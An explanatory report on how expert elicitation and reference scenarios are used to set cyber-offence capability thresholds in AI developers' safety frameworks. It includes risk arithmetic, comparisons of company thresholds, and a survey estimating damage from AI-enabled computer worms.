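# How expert judgement of attack scenarios is used to set AI capability thresholds for cyber offense

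## What experts are asked to judge, and what a capability threshold is

Developers of advanced AI models test whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks, and many have promised extra safeguards once a model's abilities pass a stated level, called a capability threshold. Setting that threshold requires an estimate of how much harm a model of a given ability would add, but such harm has rarely been measured directly. Researchers therefore write reference scenarios, which each describe one kind of attack, including who attacks whom, roughly how, and with what result. Cybersecurity specialists and forecasters then estimate how likely the attack is to succeed and how much damage it would do. This kind of structured procedure is called expert elicitation, and nuclear safety analysts have long used it. The published studies of AI-assisted cyberattacks are recent, and each relies on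 the judgement of roughly four to twenty people.

### One question and what hangs on it

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of security experts to estimate how likely a cybercrime group would be to succeed at one step of an attack with help from a large language model (LLM). In the scenario, the group attacks a large American company in the S&P 500 to steal data or money, or to collect a ransom. The step is building and installing the malicious software it needs to do this. All the experts knew about the model's ability was the hardest task it could solve from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks of graded difficulty. Forecasters in a separate study had put the group's chance of success at this step without a model at 25%. The experts gave five estimates, each time for a model that could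 solve a harder task.

That step is one of six factors in the scenario. The others are the number of groups that would try, the attempts each makes in a year, the chances of getting through the stages before and after, and the damage from each successful attack. Multiplying all six gives the expected damage per year. Suppose, for illustration, that the panel answered 50%. If the model changed nothing else, expected damage would be double what it was without the model. A developer that had set a limit on added damage beforehand could hold the model back or strengthen its safeguards if the increase exceeded that limit. The developer could also use the limit to choose a capability threshold, by finding the easiest exercise at which the experts' answer takes the added damage over the limit. The ability to solve that exercise then becomes a candidate for the threshold.

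The experts had to assume that the group could make full use of the model, either by getting round its safeguards or by holding a copy of it. Their estimates therefore describe a model without working safeguards, and a release decision also needs an estimate of how well the safeguards prevent such use. For example, if a group's chance of success were 50% with full use of the model and 25% without it, and only half the groups managed to get full use, the average chance would be 37.5%.

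### Thresholds on ability and thresholds on harm

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, while a risk threshold is a limit stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. Many older industries use risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that a failure preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. For cyber offence, the paper sketches a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

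Some developers instead use an outcome threshold, defined by a harmful result that a model would help bring about, such as the takeover of a well-defended corporate network without human help. This is closer to real harm than a list of skills, but it does not include a probability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of AI developers, notes that realistic and comprehensive scenarios for such thresholds are hard to define and test. Regulators also use compute thresholds, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

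A threshold can be based on a model's ability, which developers can measure, or on the harm it could cause, which is what people care about. Testers can give a model a hacking exercise and record whether it succeeds. Harm also depends on how many people want to attack, how skilled they are, whether they can get the model, and how well their victims defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly looked at whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely this was, which can produce thresholds that are stricter than the danger warrants. A risk threshold avoids this by accounting for likelihood, and because it can use the same units for a cyberattack and an epidemic, it lets a developer divide its safety effort consistently between them. It also commits a company before it has a finished model it wants to sell.

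Risk estimates for AI are unreliable, however, and a company facing a numerical limit has a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds, and that developers should then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide about a release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, capability thresholds had become the most common type of threshold for cyber risk in developers' frameworks by 2026. Many of them are defined in terms of "significant" or "meaningful" help to an attacker, and the Forum concedes that nobody has settled what "significant" means. Expert estimates could fill this gap by quantifying the harm expected from a given level of capability.

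Expert estimates cannot determine how much harm is too much. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, makes this point about its own work. It notes that a Californian law on AI safety uses a figure of $1 billion in economic harm, whereas OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. The same estimate could therefore be well above the first figure and well below the second.

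### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Uplift is how much access to an AI model increases an attacker's success, volume or reach. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. Efficacy uplift makes an attack more likely to succeed, volume uplift lets attackers launch more attacks, and target uplift lets them attack larger, more valuable or better-defended victims. Tests of hacking skill are most directly relevant to efficacy uplift, but a model that only saved criminals labour could substantially increase total damage without making any single attack more likely to succeed.

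Baseline risk is the expected harm without the AI capability in question, and marginal risk is the harm which that capability adds. Halstead and Righetti illustrate expected damage with an attack that has a 20% chance of happening in a year and would cost $10 billion:

Expected damage = 0.20 × $10 billion = $2 billion a year

If a new AI capability raised the chance to 35% (a figure invented for this example), expected damage would be $3.5 billion and the marginal risk $1.5 billion. Subtracting the baseline damage keeps a developer from blaming its model for attacks that would have happened anyway, or from ignoring a small change in probability that adds a lot of expected damage.

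Researchers subtract different baselines to get their marginal figures. Murray, Quarks and colleagues use a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, while Halstead and Righetti use one in which AI improves no further. Halstead and Righetti's baseline therefore includes whatever help existing models already give, so the two marginal figures measure different quantities. A model that finds flaws in software also helps the people who repair it, but Halstead and Righetti's formula for marginal damage leaves out that benefit because they consider its size contentious and hard to model.

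Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, draw their baseline figures, which describe attacks without AI, from past attack rates, incident reports and case studies, and then have a specialist review them. To test whether one reviewer was really checking the figures, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the written reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three false probabilities, and it concerned attacks without AI, where he had experience to draw on.

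### Who attacks, and in what stages

An estimated chance of success means little unless the experts know who is attacking. Most of the cyber studies use a scale from RAND (2024), the American research organisation. Its researchers developed the scale in consultation with experts for a report on protecting AI model weights (the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities) from theft. The scale sorts attack operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The table follows the definitions as Halstead and Righetti reproduce them.

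| Level | Staff | Time | Budget up to | Typical actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal group |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading cyber state, such as North Korea or Iran |
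| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, such as the US or China |

The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The levels also differ in resources other than money. An OC1 operation starts with no infrastructure, while OC4 and OC5 operations can draw on state resources such as legal cover. RAND's researchers describe the levels as points along a continuum, and each level includes the capacities of those below it.

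The scale classifies operations, so even a powerful state can run a cheap OC2 operation. To classify the attackers themselves, Halstead and Righetti defined threat actor levels TA1 to TA5, each numbered to match the highest OC level an actor can reach. A lone professional hacker is TA2, while China is TA5 and counts as a single actor however many hacking teams it has. RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* also uses the five levels of operational capacity.

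When RAND's researchers asked specialists how feasible various methods of theft were, the specialists agreed much more about the lower levels (OC1 to OC3) than about the upper ones (OC4 and OC5). Many of the national security specialists added that most of the heavily resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. Anyone estimating what such a state could do with an AI model therefore has little public evidence to work from.

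A scenario also needs a sequence. Security analysts commonly divide an attack into stages using the Cyber Kill Chain, a framework from the defence company Lockheed Martin that follows an intrusion from first preparation to the attacker's final objective. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of observed attacker behaviour from the American non-profit MITRE, has 14 categories of tactics, each representing an attacker's goal. Researchers use the stages to look for bottlenecks, the points where attackers usually fail. A model's help at a bottleneck can make the whole attack possible, but it changes little at a stage that attackers already manage.

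Dividing an attack into stages also gives experts smaller questions, each about something they may know well. They estimate the chance that each stage succeeds, assuming the earlier ones did, and the researchers multiply these estimates to get the overall chance. With many stages, a modest error repeated in every estimate becomes a large error in the total. Fourteen stages with a 90% chance each give an overall chance of about 23%, but lowering each to 80% reduces it to about 4%. Murray, Barrett and colleagues add that narrow questions force the modeller to pick particular routes and miss others, and that experts may each have a different mechanism in mind, so the combined figure may not describe any coherent attack. For these reasons, the S&P 500 scenario combines four of the ATT&CK tactics into a single step.

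### How an elicitation works

Analysts ask experts for numbers when they lack data. Hemming and Burgman (2018), in *Who to Trust?*, describe how ecologists must make urgent decisions about species such as the koala with incomplete or uninformative data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants. The *Review of SEE guidelines* (SEE is structured expert elicitation) also lists official guidance in food safety and environmental protection. Data on AI-assisted cyberattacks are similarly scarce, and the model being assessed may not exist yet.

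Expert elicitation is structured because casual conversation among experts goes wrong in predictable ways. A confident speaker can sway the others, or people can argue for an hour before noticing that they read the question differently. The Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, works in rounds. Experts answer, see the others' answers or reasons, and may then revise their own.

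The cyber panels mostly follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a modified Delphi procedure. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives instructions for running it. Each expert studies the material and makes a private first estimate. The group discusses these estimates, then each expert makes a second one individually, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, for example by taking the mean. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make people think harder about their reasons. The experts don't have to agree, and the estimates of those who still dissent are included in the combined result.

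*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol in natural resource management and found that pooled judgements almost always beat those of individuals, and that the discussion round improved the answers further. Pooling works because individual errors partly cancel, but an error shared by the whole panel does not. Experts on a new technology could easily share an error because they read the same few reports. Ecologists can also check their estimates later by counting the animals, while estimates about attacks with hypothetical AI models are much harder to check.

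As the protocol also requires, Murray, Barrett and colleagues asked experts to answer each question in their study with a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. An expert might say 30%, no lower than 10% and no higher than 60%, with 80% confidence. People tend to be overconfident in their estimates, and considering both ends of the range is meant to correct this. The range expresses the expert's uncertainty about the success rate, which is separate from whether any one attack happens to succeed.

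Ranges matter even more once the researchers multiply the factors together. Murray, Barrett and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value from the range for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible yearly damages, which can be used to estimate, for example, the chance that damage exceeds $1 billion. Two experts may both give $1 billion as their best guess for the damage from an attack, one with a range of $500 million to $2 billion and the other with a range of $100 million to $100 billion. The second expert's average loss may be several times larger, because a few enormous losses can raise an average substantially.

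## Cyber thresholds in developers' frameworks and the expert input behind them

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published frameworks for managing severe risks. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. Several of these companies mention experts when they explain how they assess danger. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the twelve publishes probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios. The frameworks therefore contain no estimates like the S&P 500 panel's, although they are where a developer would use them.

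### The Frontier Model Forum's advice on building scenarios

The closest thing to a shared method is the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report, which came out of discussions among the Forum's member companies. It describes threat modelling, or working out who might misuse a model, why and how. A company first breaks an attack into a sequence of stages, using the Cyber Kill Chain or ATT&CK. It then records its assumptions about the attacker's skills, tools, resources and intentions, and which weaknesses in the victim's systems it will consider.

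The Forum next advises companies to develop scenarios, starting from the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure or heavy losses from stolen data. Companies can identify these outcomes by studying past disasters like the NotPetya malware and the Morris Worm, consulting and surveying specialists, and holding workshops with AI researchers and cybersecurity experts. Each scenario is effectively a reference scenario, though the Forum doesn't use that term, and should specify the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the methods, the stages and the estimated impact.

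The rest of the advice connects the scenario to a model. Companies look for the stages where a model's help would matter most, perhaps in a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a simulated incident. They use industry data on real intrusions to see which factors contribute to severe harm. They may also match each scenario to tests, such as by relating an attack's feasibility to a model's score on a hacking benchmark. They revise the scenarios as attackers change their habits.

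Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked their panel to match feasibility to a benchmark score, but the Forum gives no instructions for doing this. It doesn't suggest how many experts to consult, whether to ask them for probabilities, or what to do when they disagree. It mentions surveys as a way to find worst cases, but not as a way to estimate how likely those cases are. The Forum lists the step from test performance to risk as an open question.

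The member companies have nonetheless converged on two cyber thresholds. A model crosses one if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can conduct a whole attack without human intervention. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, as a major marker.

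Highly skilled and well-resourced attackers get much less attention, though the Forum concedes that they may be able to do the most harm. Developers have a practical reason to concentrate on attackers with less skill and fewer resources, since RAND's specialists agreed most about them. But because the usual thresholds focus on novices, a panel that follows them will seldom have to consider what a model adds to an OC4 or OC5 operation. The Forum also leaves open whether a small gain for many novices should count the same as a large gain for one attacker.

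### Current wording at five companies

The table paraphrases the cyber thresholds of five developers. The Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft entries follow the Forum's compilation, which was accurate as of January 2026. Meta has since replaced its framework, so its entry comes from the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The OpenAI entry follows the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI was still applying when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August 2026.

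| Developer | Cyber threshold, in outline |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: without human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or it devises and executes new attack strategies from a general goal. |
| Google DeepMind | One level: the model gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". |
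| Meta | Three outcomes, each with large-scale casualties or significant financial loss: an easier or cheaper cyberattack; automated exploitation of critical flaws in popular software; fraud, extortion and scams at scale. |
| Amazon | The model gives a moderately skilled person material uplift, beyond public research and tools, in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation. |
| Microsoft | Four levels. High: meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium skilled attacker in highly disruptive or destructive attacks. Critical: meaningful uplift to a low-skilled attacker in exploiting major flaws, or novel and effective strategies for a well-resourced expert against well-defended targets. |

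OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and during development for one that reaches Critical. In the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic called the High threshold "pretty vague" and thought the Critical one extremely high. The critic also worried that models might enormously increase what human attackers can do before they automate anything, and so stay below High. Such models might still reach High, because OpenAI gives automation as one way of removing bottlenecks, and OpenAI decides whether a large gain in human productivity counts as another.

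OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the legal requirements of California and the European Union, contains a second set of levels. Tier 3 repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. Tier 2 uses the High definition and adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Tier 1 ranges from help no better than public resources to material technical assistance with attacks that use known methods, so even a model in the lowest tier may give an attacker real help.

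Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk calculation because it is about expected harm. The company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also refers to "reference scenarios" and to a baseline without generative AI. To apply the cyber threshold as written, someone would have to estimate how often attacks succeed with and without the model, and how much damage they do. But the threshold gives no figure for "severe scale". The previous version of the framework had two cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks, and Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's scores because the new version merged them into a single, less precise definition. They report a similar change at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version of August 2025 left out.

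Meta's framework has the most detailed scenarios of the five, and it changed the most between versions. In the first version, the target of the main cyber scenario was a corporate network protected by best practice, with every known flaw repaired. In the second, the target only needs security that is "typical for that class", but the outcome now also has to include large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta used to define its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. Now a model reaches the High level if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to one, which is easier to satisfy because a model can contribute to something that was already possible.

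Meta includes a scenario only if it meets four criteria. The scenario must have a plausible causal path that testers can simulate, and its outcome must be catastrophic, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An outcome is net new if nobody could cause it at that scale or cost using existing tools without general-purpose AI. The baseline is therefore a world without such AI, as in the work of Murray, Quarks and colleagues. The last criterion excludes harm that builds up slowly and can be partly repaired, which Meta leaves to its other safety processes.

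Meta also publishes test scores that trigger further steps. Its testers first give a model simple hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. If the chance of at least one success in ten attempts reaches 75% in any category of exercise, Meta provisionally rates the model High and doesn't deploy it until harder tests are complete. This is a low bar, since a model that solves an exercise on 13% of attempts has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten. A low bar suits a first screen, which should miss as little as possible. Meta's examples of a final High rating include a model that compromises a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off the standard alarms.

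These numbers make the framework easier to check than most, but they only concern performance on tests. In its account of the procedure, Meta doesn't derive the 75% from an estimate of harm, or say how often a model that succeeds on the test network would help a criminal cause significant financial loss.

Anthropic's entry in the Forum's compilation is out of date and is not a reliable guide to the company's current position on cyber. In January 2026, the entry covered the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", and METR listed cyber operations among the subjects of the policy then in force, version 2.2. Anthropic replaced that version in February. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, centres on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and on Risk Reports, which are reviewed externally. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*,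 GovAI's reviewers hoped that other companies would adopt the roadmaps and reports, but feared that some would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI has also stated that the 2026 policy leaves cyber out. The headings of version 3.4 are consistent with that statement but don't prove it, since they mention no field of risk at all.

### How much uplift counts, and compared with what

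Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by "sufficient" uplift, Amazon by "material" uplift and Microsoft by "meaningful" uplift, while Meta asks whether a model would "substantially" contribute. None of these definitions quantifies its term. Microsoft argues that its qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still developing.

Suppose a model raised a novice group's chance of success from 1% to 3%. One assessor could call the increase significant because the chance tripled, while another could dismiss it because 97 in 100 attempts would still fail, and both would be applying the threshold correctly. Expert elicitation could at least shift the debate to how much harm the model would add.

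The baseline for measuring uplift matters as much as the adjective describing it. Amazon measures uplift against other publicly available research and tools, a baseline that rises whenever anyone releases a stronger model or tool. If two companies released equally dangerous models in turn, the second could therefore truthfully report little uplift. Meta's scenarios compare cost and time with what is feasible without advanced AI, which gives a more stable baseline.

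Stelling and colleagues raise this concern about relative standards in general, because if one company lowers its standard, the baseline for the others falls too. They also report the industry's counterargument, from an earlier Frontier Model Forum publication, that a fixed threshold could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both points are fair, but a panel's estimate of uplift means little unless the organisers have told the experts which baseline to use.

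### What counts as severe harm

A few documents put figures on the harm they are meant to prevent.

| Document | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | | $1 billion |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident |
| xAI, risk management framework | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
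| Meta, second version | "Large-scale casualties" | "Significant financial loss" |

The xAI figures apply to weapons of mass destruction and to cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Stelling and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" without defining it. The Amazon and Microsoft thresholds describe serious attacks without giving figures.

OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm differ more than a hundredfold in monetary terms. OpenAI explains that the governance framework meets a legal baseline, while the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks and may define catastrophe differently. This division is reasonable, but the two documents describe nearly the same abilities at their upper levels. If OpenAI had based each threshold on expert estimates of the harm to expect from a model of a given ability, the threshold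 for the much larger harm would presumably have required a more capable model. The company more likely described abilities it considered alarming and attached the harm figures separately.

Even the documents that quantify harm don't give its probability. Stelling and colleagues found no company that states its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. A 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion attack is a very different risk from a 40% chance, but none of the twelve frameworks indicates which its developer would accept.

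### Red lines, yellow lines and legal requirements

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses scenarios more explicitly. It draws red lines at outcomes the lab considers unacceptable and yellow lines at concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to them. Each scenario specifies the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the ability that makes the threat possible. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine release with monitoring. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and if it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or release.

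This arrangement gives an early warning because a model reaches the scenario before the outcome. The researchers tested 18 language models in July 2025 and placed none above the yellow line for cyber offence. That result is now old, because in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached the company's Critical level. Shanghai AI Lab explains its lines by analysing the three elements and does not describe an expert panel.

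European and Californian rules now require developers to write thresholds down. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, companies that sign must define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither provision requires a company to consult an expert panel or to publish the estimates behind its thresholds.

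OpenAI's governance framework, which also serves as the company's public summary for the EU Code, is an example of what compliance can look like. In it, OpenAI reports that it models systemic risks and estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offence. The framework includes neither the estimates nor the method.

California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. The penalty gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to word them loosely, since it is hard to prove that anyone has violated a threshold of "meaningful" uplift.

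### What companies disclose about their experts

Meta gives the fullest description of its expert input. It holds workshops with experts, including outsiders "where relevant", to identify new catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios. If a workshop identifies any, Meta designs new tests for them, again with outside advice where relevant. For some kinds of risk, the experts will include government officials, who have knowledge that others lack. For fraud and scams, internal and external experts help find the bottlenecks that AI could remove. Meta also notes that experts disagree considerably about how and when AI capabilities will develop.

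Meta describes a process for generating scenarios, but it doesn't name the experts, say how many there were, reproduce the questions they were asked, or report how much their answers differed. It presents the move from best-practice to typical security without attributing it to expert input. It also withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency with security.

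OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from external experts when it assesses systemic risks or decides whether safeguards are adequate. These experts might evaluate a model independently, test its safeguards, or advise the Safety Advisory Group, a company body that also approves the threat models under the Preparedness Framework. The governance framework doesn't include the names or number of any experts consulted, the questions put to them, or their answers. In August 2026 OpenAI cited "expert assessments" alongside test results in its conclusion about the Critical level. Experts in that role judge whether a model has reached an existing threshold, which is different from helping to set it.

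Google DeepMind says it identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 10% on seeking outside guidance about its risk tolerance, based on its references to high-quality research and to information shared in industry forums. Amazon and Microsoft scored zero on the same criterion, and the threshold definitions that METR and the Forum reproduce from them do not mention experts. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its policy to seek outside input while developing and conducting its capability assessments. Under its current policy, external review comes after the company has written a Risk Report.

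None of these accounts states how many people a company consulted about cyberattacks, what it asked them, or whether any answer changed a threshold. Secrecy is partly justified, because a detailed scenario could help an attacker and some specialists cannot be named. But a company could safely publish the number of experts it consulted, their general backgrounds, the spread of their answers, and its questions with details limited to the attacker, target and outcome. Without this information, outsiders cannot judge how carefully the company consulted its experts.

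### How the frameworks score on risk modelling

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On risk modelling, the analysis of how a danger could turn into actual harm, Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%. The other ten scored between 4% and 29%. Meta did best because it published a threat scenario for each catastrophic outcome and committed to mapping the causal pathways to it. xAI published what the assessors considered the best example in any framework, but its five steps describe how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon rather than carry out a cyberattack.

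Two other companies come close to quantifying risk. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, and Nvidia defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability. Neither applies its ratings to worked-out scenarios.

The scores are based on what a company has written down, so a poor process described at length could score better than excellent panels run in private. The assessors also scored Meta's first framework and Anthropic's version 2.2, both since replaced. SaferAI is not neutral, because it helped to write the framework of G42, one of the companies it assessed. Murray and Papadatos, who co-wrote the report, also led the study that put the S&P 500 scenario to a panel. They have a stake in quantitative risk modelling, which the report's criteria favour. But SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can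 check them.

One criterion directly relevant to the use of expert judgement is whether a company bases its thresholds and the matching safeguards on risk modelling, to show that the remaining risk stays below a stated limit. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%, largely for explaining why models of a given ability need a given level of protection against theft. OpenAI and Meta scored 25%. No company had justified in advance that its thresholds were at the right level.

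## A survey that made the harm estimate conditional on a test result

A developer whose model passes a demanding hacking test still has to estimate how much harm to expect from it, and the published frameworks give no figures. Halstead and Righetti tried to supply one for computer worms, malicious programs that spread between machines on their own. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and forecasters about future risks. Together they described a hypothetical test result to cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and asked how much damage worms would do with and without that result.

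The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has used this design for other risks. For its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how particular LLM capabilities would change it. METR (2025) ran a smaller pilot with FRI, in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how AI progress would accelerate given several hypothetical evaluation results. The worm survey, which Halstead and Righetti also call a pilot, is about the same size as METR's.

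### Who answered, and what they had read

The organisers emailed 33 people. They chose the experts by convenience, approaching specialists who were available and easy to reach. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts replied, though 2 of the experts completed only a shorter version. A second wave in December 2025 and January 2026 again drew 13 superforecasters, but only 4 experts. Participants received about $700 on average.

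Small changes in wording can move a forecast a lot, so the organisers tested their questions on a few experts and superforecasters in two rounds, each time rewriting those that people had read differently. Participants in the main survey also received a 16-page briefing, cut down from a draft of the GovAI report. It left out Halstead and Righetti's own probabilities and reasoning, because people tend to stay close to the first number they see. Halstead and Righetti later concluded that sharing everything would have been better, since they could then have seen why respondents disagreed with them. The IDEA protocol would have let them share everything and still get independent first estimates, because its experts commit to a private estimate before they see anyone else's.

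The respondents never discussed their answers with each other or with the authors, and had no chance to read other people's reasons and revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that biorisk forecasts converged into a notably narrower range once respondents had seen the results of a laboratory trial and each other's forecasts. Narrower forecasts aren't necessarily better, but without discussion it is hard to tell whether two people in the worm survey disagreed about hackers or about the meaning of the question.

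In the first wave, respondents estimated how able and willing various attackers were over three months, estimated the total risk directly, and judged two policies for reducing it. The second wave repeated only the questions on ability and willingness, this time over twelve months to match the paper's yearly risk estimate. It also let respondents consider a report by Anthropic on the misuse of its models in cyberattacks. The published figures on ability and willingness therefore come from the 4 experts and 13 superforecasters in the second wave, while the direct estimates come from the larger group that answered the first wave months earlier.

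### The hypothetical test result

Respondents considered two conditions. In the baseline, AI did not improve any further. In the other, which Halstead and Righetti call Elite Exploit Uplift, a study at the end of 2025 shows that access to the most advanced AI models enables 25% of TA2 attackers, the lone professional hackers, to develop "elite exploits" with three months of full-time effort. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An elite exploit works against more than ten million systems, requires no action by the victim, and gives a distant attacker extensive control. Respondents also had to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

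The authors chose this ability because they think the main obstacle to another worm like WannaCry or NotPetya is obtaining elite exploits. They estimate that in 2017 WannaCry did roughly $1 billion of damage and NotPetya roughly $10 billion. When they published in 2026, they found it hard to rule out that an open model as strong as Anthropic's Claude Mythos would meet the condition.

A result of this kind is closer to real attacks than a benchmark score. The S&P 500 panel had to guess what a model's success at a set exercise would mean for a criminal group, whereas Elite Exploit Uplift measures how many people succeed at a task that matters. This result is also far harder to obtain, because the study in the survey would require professional hackers to work with a model for three months, while a developer needs only a computer to run Cybench.

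Respondents could reasonably infer more from the finding than it stated. Some pointed out that it might also indicate greater ability among the stronger attackers, TA3 to TA5. Halstead and Righetti add that an AI good at writing exploits would probably also be good at the other tasks in building a worm, since general coding ability may underlie both. The estimates therefore reflect the harm expected if such a study appeared, including the effects of whatever else its AI models can do. If a developer's model had this skill but few others, the survey would overstate the damage to expect from it.

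### From ability and willingness to yearly damage

Halstead and Righetti's risk model covers data-damaging worms, which wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on a large number of systems. For each of the five classes of attacker it has two probabilities. Capability is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the class could launch such a worm within a year if it wanted to. Willingness is the chance that at least one member of the class would launch one if it could. Multiplying them gives p, the chance that the class attacks in a given year:

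p = capability × willingness

The next step combines the five classes. The chance that a class does not attack is 1 − p, so multiplying these figures for all five gives the chance of a year without an attack:

Chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Adding the five values of p would count a year twice if two classes attacked in it. The expected damage is the combined chance multiplied by the damage per attack, and the marginal damage is the expected damage minus the baseline figure.

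As an invented example, suppose a worm does $10 billion of damage and there are two classes of attacker. TA2 hackers have a capability of 1% and a willingness of 50%, so p is 0.5%. TA4 states have a capability of 50% and a willingness of 5%, so p is 2.5%.

Baseline chance = 1 − (0.995 × 0.975) ≈ 3.0%

Baseline damage ≈ 0.030 × $10 billion ≈ $0.30 billion a year

Now an AI model raises TA2 capability to 25% and changes nothing else. The value of p for TA2 becomes 12.5%.

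New chance = 1 − (0.875 × 0.975) ≈ 14.7%

New damage ≈ 0.147 × $10 billion ≈ $1.47 billion a year

The marginal damage is about $1.17 billion a year. States accounted for about five-sixths of the baseline risk, but the increase comes entirely from individual hackers, who were already willing to attack but lacked the ability.

The calculation counts only the first major worm of the year. A first attack could frighten companies into improving their security or inspire imitators, but the calculation leaves out both effects. It also treats the classes as independent. If the same events, such as a war or a newly discovered flaw in popular software, made several classes likely to attack in the same year, the chance of at least one attack would be lower than the formula gives.

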